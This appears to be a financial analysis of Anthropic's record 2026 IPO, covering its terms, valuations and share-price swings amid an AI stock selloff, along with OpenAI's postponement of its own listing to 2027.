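AI shares dropped sharply in the first week of November after Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress in 2027, and investors feared stricter AI regulation and closer scrutiny of data centers. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% that week and lost nearly $2.5 trillion of market value in one session, according to *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026). On Monday 9 November, Nvidia shares fell more than 4% after the company's board opened an investigation into reports about its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

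The fall spread well beyond AI. On 19 November, Anthropic's first day of trading, the main US indexes were at seven-month lows. That week the S&P 500 and the Dow entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak.

In February, investors feared that AI would replace software. AI developers were likely to benefit, and a fund could protect itself by selling software shares. In November, investors doubted the AI companies' own prospects. They worried that politicians would block data centers, that higher interest rates would make the centers more expensive, and that revenue would never justify the spending. AI infrastructure shares had already fallen in July over the worry about revenue.

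Investors still believed, as they had in February, that AI was powerful. Fears about AI safety were making them more nervous, and Anthropic had added to those fears by warning in its prospectus that its models might soon speed up AI research dramatically, which could be a serious safety risk. An investor could sell AI shares because they believed AI was extremely powerful and expected governments to step in.

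Paul Kedrosky had expected investors to sell AI stocks to pay for Anthropic's shares. Some funds may have raised cash early, but this was probably a minor cause of the fall in AI shares. The worst week came before Anthropic had set a price range, and the Nasdaq lost about 27 times as much value in one day as the whole IPO raised.

### The terms, and how the offering grew

Anthropic (2026) launched the offering at $70 to $78 a share. It planned to set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors in the US and abroad, depending on demand.

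| | Terms of 10 November | Final terms, 18 November | With the overallotment option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $70 to $78 | $83 | $83 |
| New shares | 801.4 million | 956.4 million | 1,103.4 million |
| Existing owners' shares | 23.6 million | 23.6 million | 23.6 million |
| Total shares | 825 million | 980 million | 1,127 million |
| Amount raised | $61.1 billion (midpoint) | $81.3 billion | $93.5 billion |

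Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares by adding 155 million new shares at the last moment. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still listed 825 million on 17 November. It registered the extra shares in a short additional filing that took effect immediately. The 980 million shares do not include the overallotment option, as Anthropic (2026) made clear when it announced the price. That option grew along with the offering, from 123.75 million shares to 147 million.

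Anthropic and the selling shareholders raised $20.3 billion more than they would have by selling 825 million shares at the $74 midpoint. About $12.9 billion of this came from selling another 155 million shares, and about $7.4 billion came from the extra $9 on each of the original 825 million.

The underwriters exercised their full overallotment option within two days, and Anthropic (2026) reported final proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company. The IPO beat SpaceX's record both without the overallotment shares ($81.3 billion against $75 billion) and with them ($93.5 billion against $86.25 billion).

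Some reports give a total of $119.5 billion, which includes the private share sale. Seven companies had agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock at the IPO price if the IPO went through. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

Most of the seven buyers make or supply computing hardware, so Anthropic will pay part of their money back to companies in the group. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) puts its agreements with Google and Broadcom at almost $300 billion, nearly a third of its commitments. Investors had worried about this kind of circular spending in July. It matters less here than it would for a company with few outside customers, because Anthropic's revenue comes mainly from people and businesses that use its models. Still, the seven buyers had reasons to invest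 that an ordinary fund did not have.

### $1.02 trillion or $1.4 trillion

Press reports at the launch valued Anthropic at either $1.02 trillion or $1.4 trillion. At $78 a share, the top of the range, those valuations imply about 13.1 billion and 17.9 billion shares respectively. Nolan confirms that the $1.4 trillion figure is fully diluted, and the $1.02 trillion figure fits the number of outstanding shares.

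| | Outstanding shares | Fully diluted shares |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the range, $78 | $1.02 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Offer price, $83 | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| First close, $97.17 | $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| First trade, $111.50 | $1.5 trillion | $2.0 trillion |

Some of these values are estimates, scaled from the reported ones. They show why Anthropic could be valued at $1.5 trillion on Wednesday evening but, after a 17% rise, at $1.3 trillion on Thursday. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the fully diluted value at the offer price, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) evidently counts outstanding shares.

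The gap of nearly 5 billion shares is unusually wide. It presumably reflects options and stock awards for employees, and perhaps shares owed to noteholders. The fully diluted figure is more useful to investors, because most of those shares will probably be issued eventually.

The rise from $965 billion in May to $1.5 trillion also overstates the private investors' gain, because the second figure includes the money raised in November. Without that money, the company was worth about $1.38 trillion at $83 a share. If May's valuation was also fully diluted, and Anthropic issued few shares in between, those investors gained about 43% in six months.

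### Votes

Buyers of Anthropic's stock got very little control over the company. Their Class A shares have one vote each, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission and the interests of other people it affects against shareholders' profits. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely.

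### Why Anthropic could sell when Liftoff could not

Anthropic set its price range after the worst week of the fall, whereas Liftoff had set its range just before its closest rival lost a fifth of its value, and in February had no time to start again. Investors had already cut their valuations of Anthropic from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in October, and the company and its banks then chose a range that reached only $1.4 trillion. The final price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, the figure investors had been considering a month earlier, so pricing above the range was less significant than it seems. Liftoff had similarly priced above its range in June, after cutting that range by a quarter.

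A low range cannot be the whole explanation, because the market kept falling during the roadshow. Investors also had no close substitute for Anthropic, since no other leading developer whose main business was AI models had listed, and OpenAI had moved its IPO to 2027. In February, by contrast, a fund that wanted an advertising technology stock could buy AppLovin for much less than a week earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the week of Anthropic's IPO that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, although he has an interest in saying so. Scarcity does not help a company that investors consider overpriced, as was the case with Clear Street, which had no obvious listed peer.

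New information also helped. On the day the roadshow began, Anthropic disclosed that its annualized revenue, which assumes that recent revenue continues for a year, had reached about $81 billion at the end of October, up from $71 billion in late September. This 14% rise in about a month eased some of October's worries about slowing growth. Liftoff's business was growing more slowly, by about a third in a year.

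The seven corporate buyers may have reassured other investors, much as a cornerstone order does. Unlike BlackRock's order for Clear Street, their purchases were in addition to the public offering, so they did not leave fewer shares for everyone else. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* that MSCI, which compiles widely used share indexes, planned to add Anthropic at the end of November, and that one research firm estimated index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. Professional investors therefore had a reason to order shares in the IPO, because index funds would soon have to buy them.

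Anthropic also had $146.6 billion available, so it could have postponed the IPO for months. Liftoff, by contrast, had planned to use most of its proceeds to repay debt.

### The share price since 19 November

| Date in 2026 | Price | Return from offer | Change from the first trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November (first trade) | $111.50 | +34% | – |
| 19 November (first close) | $97.17 | +17% | −13% |
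| 23 November | about $87.50 | +5% | −22% |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −1% | −27% |
| 3 December | $82.79 | 0% | −26% |
| 4 December | $91.88 | +11% | −18% |

The prices for 23 November and 3 December are worked out from the next day's percentage changes.

At the first trade, investors briefly paid the $2 trillion that people had talked about in September. The first-day return of 17% was only a third of the recent average for IPOs priced above their range. Even so, the money left on the table was huge:

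1,127 million shares × ($97.17 − $83) = $16.0 billion

This figure includes the overallotment shares and is slightly smaller than SpaceX's $16.6 billion, which also includes them. Without those shares, Anthropic's figure is $13.9 billion. The formula does not count the further $4.4 billion that the seven corporate buyers gained on their shares at the first close.

About two thirds of these gains had disappeared by the close on Monday 23 November. Other AI stocks rallied that day because Nvidia had reinstated Huang, but Anthropic's did not. On Tuesday it fell below $83, according to Reuters' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* (2026). At that day's close, the money left on the table, measured the same way, was negative $1.2 billion, meaning that investors had overpaid by that amount.

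By 20 November the underwriters had bought all 147 million overallotment shares from Anthropic, giving the company another $12.2 billion. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) pointed out, the underwriters no longer needed to buy shares in the market. They could therefore do little more to support the stock, which left new shareholders with less protection.

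Insider sales also attracted attention. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, each sold more than 3.37 million shares to the underwriters as part of the IPO, at about $83 a share, for over $280 million. The sales took place the day after the debut because the deal closed that day, not because they were selling into the rally. Other employees and insiders could sell some of their stock from the first day of trading, which may have added to the supply, and more shares will become available after earnings reports.

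On Friday 4 December the stock rose 10.98%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). Nvidia, Broadcom and SpaceX all fell that day, and the reason for Anthropic's rise is unclear. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction to other large AI stocks on both 23 November and 4 December, although Reuters had described it as a proxy for the whole AI sector. Anthropic buys computing power and Nvidia sells it, so news that hurts one need not hurt the other.

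### Was it worth $1.5 trillion?

Three brokers, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, started coverage with positive views and price targets of up to $150. None is among the 22 banks Anthropic named as managers of the offering, so they had less reason to flatter the company than the banks that sold AGI's stock and then covered it. Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research credited Anthropic with using its capital efficiently, but expected the coming quarters to test that efficiency as the company takes direct control of more of its computing.

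Before the roadshow, Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook estimated that Anthropic was worth $1.42 trillion, slightly less than its value at the offer price. He thought the value could fall to $1.27 trillion if the company spent more than $600 billion on computing before 2031 and its revenue did not keep up. Its commitments due by then come to $447.5 billion, though Anthropic may well add to them.

Will Hobbs of the investment firm Brooks Macdonald found the valuation "too rich for our tastes" (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). He questioned how well Anthropic could keep competitors out and how large its market would be. The first concern is serious because anyone can download cheaper models, which Anthropic itself has warned could push prices down. The billionaire investor Ken Fisher advised people to think twice about buying in the IPO or straight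 after it, because better opportunities often come later. Shares that sold for $111.50 on the first morning were available for 27% less the following Tuesday.

Peter Andersen, who runs an investment firm, told Reuters that the IPO "probably came in overpriced" and that the market was now finding the true value. The evidence for this is weak, because the stock had dropped only about 1% below its offer price by 24 November, in a falling market, and was 11% above it on 4 December. The price of the first trade looks much more clearly too high than the offer price does.

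Fiona Cincotta of the broker StoneX raised a more basic risk, that Anthropic will develop more slowly and earn less if governments or lenders slow the building of data centers. A slowdown would also hurt its competitors, but that wouldn't help shareholders who have paid for rapid growth.

The two sides can cite very different revenue multiples for the same share price. On 24 November Anthropic was worth about 40 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, compared with 22 times for Figma at its IPO. It was worth about 18 times its annualized October revenue of $81 billion. The lower multiple is more informative for a company growing this quickly, but only if customers keep spending at October's rate. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates and could not promise any growth.

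## OpenAI: a confidential filing and a listing moved to 2027

OpenAI planned to go public in the same season as Anthropic and filed with the SEC a week after it, but then postponed the sale until 2027. OpenAI had not yet published a price or started a roadshow, so it could wait without the public price cut that Clear Street and AGI had to make.

### How the date moved

Sam Altman first spoke publicly of an IPO in the fall of 2025, calling it the "most likely path" for OpenAI given how much capital it needed, according to the Associated Press' *We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it* (2026). Late that year the finance chief, Sarah Friar, said OpenAI was not pursuing one. But the company later hired bankers and lawyers for a listing in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*. In March it raised $122 billion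 from private investors.

On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had filed a confidential draft registration statement. The company said it had not decided on timing and that "it may be a while". The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reported that Altman then told staff to expect an IPO "within the next year" and described the filing as a way to keep "optionality if we want to go sooner".

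In late June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward listing in 2027. According to Quartz's summary of the report, advisers had given Altman a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower one. Altman called anything below $1 trillion a nonstarter.

Since then OpenAI's executives have kept to 2027. Friar told staff on 19 August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if growth held up. On 11 September Altman ruled out 2026, which Estrada (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* was the first time anyone at the company had done so on the record. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company would be ready in 2027 and could go public that year. OpenAI has not announced a date.

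### $730 billion or $852 billion

Press reports give two valuations for the March funding round. Both are correct, because one leaves out the new money and the other includes it:

$730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion

Investors call the $730 billion figure the pre-money valuation and the $852 billion figure the post-money valuation. The March investors own $122 billion of an $852 billion company, or about 14%, so their gain or loss depends on how a later valuation compares with $852 billion. Quartz compared Altman's $1 trillion target with $730 billion and found a gap of nearly $270 billion, but the March investors would have gained only 17% at $1 trillion.

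### Holding out for $1 trillion

If price was the obstacle in June, private investors removed it within months.

| Date in 2026 | Valuation | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| March | $852 billion | Agreed, including the new money |
| June | $1 trillion | Altman's reported minimum for an IPO |
| Mid-September | $1.2 trillion | Investors' offer for a private round |
| Mid-September | $1.5 trillion | OpenAI's own view of its worth |
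| 1 October | $1.4 trillion | Target for a $30 billion round |
| 22 October | $1.25 trillion | Reduced target, before the new money |
| 6 November | $1.25 trillion | Agreed for the first $11 billion |

The September figures come from *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors had resisted the October target of $1.4 trillion. They had reason to, because a new report gave a lower figure for OpenAI's revenue. At the start of October, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) had put revenue at nearly $70 billion a year. The Financial Times then reported net annualized revenue of $50 billion, a figure cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). "Net" suggests that the lower figure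 excludes money OpenAI passes on to partners, though that may not explain the whole difference.

The round gave the March investors a paper gain of about 47%, but it made an IPO harder. A $1 trillion listing, which in June would have been a step up from $852 billion, would now be a fall of a fifth. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, calls this a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than in the previous round.

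Anthropic's IPO provides a rough guide to what OpenAI might be worth on the public market. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about 21 times its annualized revenue in late September. The same multiple would value OpenAI, with $50 billion in annualized revenue, at about $1.06 trillion. A multiple based on third-quarter revenue, which was $17 billion at Anthropic and $10 billion at OpenAI, gives about $880 billion. Pejic put both companies' growth at roughly 50% a quarter, so growth would not justify a higher multiple for OpenAI. OpenAI's operating loss was also 24 times as large as Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable.

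A down round is unpleasant, but companies can survive one. Most of the unicorns that listed in 2025 did so below an earlier private valuation. But if Altman still rules out a lower price, the minimum he would accept has probably risen since June.

### SpaceX and the state of the market

Advisers also pointed to SpaceX's shares, which had dropped from $202 to $153 in about a week, and warned that small investors were unlikely to be enthusiastic about OpenAI. The drop was weak evidence of what a company could get for its shares in an IPO, because SpaceX had sold its stock at $135 and its IPO buyers were still 13% ahead when the New York Times published its report. The warning looked more convincing in July, after SpaceX had fallen below its offer price.

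It looks even weaker now that Anthropic has raised more than SpaceX did, in a worse market. But OpenAI could not match Anthropic's results, and a poor market does the most harm to companies with weaker financial results.

### Friar's caution

Friar had told some associates that OpenAI was aiming to list in 2027, according to a Reuters report that Quartz cites. In April the press reported friction between Altman and Friar over whether OpenAI could pay for its future computing contracts if growth did not pick up. The two called the reports "ridiculous" in a joint statement.

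In *OpenAI*, a note for PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) treats the denial as a sign that the reports were close to the truth, which is weak reasoning because executives would also deny a false report. Friar did have grounds for concern, since OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year after losing business customers and programmers to Anthropic. Brockman has since confirmed that growth slowed in the first half.

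Rolfes concluded in April that mid- to late 2027 was a realistic time to list, because investors would want to see several more quarters of good results. This is probably the best reason for waiting. Growth recovered after OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. Annualized revenue rose 20% from June to July, and the portion from businesses rose 32%. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI would have had only one or two good quarters to show investors. If the recovery lasts, it could have four or more by the middle of 2027.

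### How much OpenAI has promised to spend

Estimates of OpenAI's commitments run from about $600 billion to $1.15 trillion, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About $600 billion | OpenAI, to investors in February | Total spending on computing that it is targeting by 2030 |
| More than $665 billion | The Information, in July | Commitments for chips and data centers |
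| More than $1.15 trillion | Rolfes, in April | Multi-year obligations to seven suppliers |

The $600 billion is a spending target, although Quartz describes it as a commitment. OpenAI can lower it without the supplier consent it would need to get out of a contract. The largest figure comes from adding up announced deals, including $350 billion with Broadcom, $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Rolfes's own breakdown comes to $1.25 trillion, and the lower total evidently leaves out a $100 billion expansion of OpenAI's contract with Amazon. Some of these deals probably run well past 2030, and announced sums often include purchases that depend on later decisions, so the total is a poor guide to what OpenAI must pay in any one year.

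The Oracle contract is a better measure of the strain. Rolfes says it requires $60 billion a year from 2027, which is more than the $53 billion he expected OpenAI to earn in net revenue that year. His revenue forecast now looks too low, since annualized revenue had nearly reached $53 billion by the end of September 2026. Even so, OpenAI also has to pay its staff and the six other suppliers on the list.

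Rolfes also contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, whose obligations were then about one twelfth as large. By the end of September, however, Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion, more than The Information counted for OpenAI in July, and investors still bought its shares. They evidently will accept enormous commitments from a company that comes close to covering its costs. OpenAI is not close to covering its own, with $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs in 2025. Its net loss that year was $38.5 billion, of which about $17.6 billion arose outside its ordinary operations.

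### Altman's case for staying private

In June Altman told staff that progress on self-improving AI could delay the IPO, because "technology and the world may change in surprising ways" and it might be better to be private while that happened. By September his argument was about safety. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had just resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI developers were acting irresponsibly. Altman told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".

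A listed company has to report every quarter, and its share price can fall when it spends more or delays a product. Managers who might need to hold back a profitable model for safety reasons could reasonably want to avoid that pressure. OpenAI made a similar but vaguer point in its June statement, saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company".

But Anthropic, the company Coxon had resigned from, faced the same fears. It published its registration statement about six weeks after Altman's interview, warning investors about the safety risks of its models. It also gave its founders and a trust enough votes to overrule shareholders. OpenAI already has some of the same protection because it is a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit.

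The order of events also counts against safety as the main reason for the delay. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, notes that the date had been 2027 for months while the explanation changed from valuation to readiness to safety, but adds that this does not make the safety explanation untrue. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, wonders whether it was easier to talk about a future catastrophe than about present problems. Altman had probably decided against a 2026 listing before Coxon resigned, and the resignation gave him a more attractive reason.

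### Can OpenAI afford to wait?

Rolfes subtitled the April note "The IPO that cannot afford to wait". In Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?*, Rolfes argued that OpenAI had the most to lose from a delay because it was already short of capital and needed public markets to fund its losses. Nate Elliott of the research firm Emarketer told the Associated Press that OpenAI had few other sources of money. Altman conceded part of this in the June message to staff, saying that computing costs could bring the IPO forward.

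Friar took the opposite view in August, telling staff that the $122 billion raised in March gave OpenAI flexibility and that an IPO was just "another fundraise" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

Rough arithmetic supports Friar for now. An operating loss 24 times Anthropic's would be about $13.6 billion for the third quarter. OpenAI had raised another $15 billion by 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which brings the year's total to $137 billion. That would cover ten such quarters, or fewer than five if the Oracle payments add $15 billion a quarter from 2027 and revenue stays flat. Revenue is growing quickly, which would make the money last longer, but OpenAI has been spending the money it raised in March since the spring. On these figures, it can wait until 2027 to list without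 much trouble. Waiting until 2028 would probably require another very large private round, and Kitson reports that OpenAI wanted the latest one partly as a cushion in case the listing slips.

Rolfes also objected that the first company to list would set the valuation multiple for AI developers, and that if Anthropic went first, OpenAI would have to accept it. This has largely happened. Lise Buyer of the IPO adviser Class V Group agreed that the first company defines the terms, but told Morningstar that the second can learn from the first one's difficulties. OpenAI can now see how investors reacted to Anthropic's computing bills and slower third-quarter growth and prepare its own answers, though this does not narrow the gap between the two companies' losses.

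### SoftBank and the employees

The delay hurt some of OpenAI's backers more than OpenAI itself. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, fell more than 12% on the Friday after the New York Times report. SoftBank had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI and had taken out a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan meant to be replaced by longer-term financing, to help pay for it. The loan is due in March 2027.

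Even an IPO on the original schedule might not have let SoftBank sell shares in time. If OpenAI had listed in October with the usual 180-day lock-up, SoftBank would have had to hold its stock until April. A listing would still have made the stake easier to borrow against, because lenders can see the price of listed shares and sell them quickly. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at the Japanese bank Resona Holdings, told Bloomberg that a market price for OpenAI would also narrow the discount at which SoftBank's own shares trade. SoftBank will now probably have to repay or refinance the loan before OpenAI lists. It still increased its exposure by buying more OpenAI stock in the November round, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

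OpenAI's employees can't sell their shares on an exchange either. In June Altman announced a sale of employee stock at $687.69 a share. Such sales let staff turn some of their pay into cash, but the company sets the timing and price. Anthropic's employees could sell some of their shares on the first day of trading. That may matter for recruitment, because the two companies compete for the same researchers.

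The delay may also have hurt smaller software companies. Brian White, who helps run technology investment banking at Piper Sandler, told Morningstar that OpenAI and Anthropic needed to go public before other software IPOs could follow.

### A private round that looked like a reduced IPO

OpenAI's fall fundraising resembled the offerings that ran into trouble in February. It had sought up to $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation. By 6 November it had $11 billion at $1.25 trillion and expected up to $9 billion more. The valuation was 17% lower than it had sought, and the round was likely to be at least a third smaller. Similarly, Liftoff's offer price in June was 18% below the midpoint of its February range, and it raised 39% less.

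Raising money privately made these cuts much easier for OpenAI to bear. It could take the money in parts as investors agreed, whereas a company on its roadshow must sell the whole offering in one evening. OpenAI's original target was also so high that the reduced price was still far above the March price. Few of the companies that postponed IPOs in 2026 could raise private money on such terms. Kraken's private valuation fell by a third after it stopped work on its IPO, and Clear Street borrowed $400 million at 7.85% a year.

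Clear Street's failed IPO is also a reason for caution about OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation, because Clear Street's $12 billion private valuation came from selling about 1% of its stock. OpenAI had likewise sold about 1.2% of its stock to raise $15 billion by mid-November. SoftBank, one of the buyers, already had tens of billions of dollars invested in OpenAI, and so had a strong interest in a high valuation. In an IPO on the scale of Anthropic's, OpenAI would have to sell several times as much stock, mostly to investors with no such interest.
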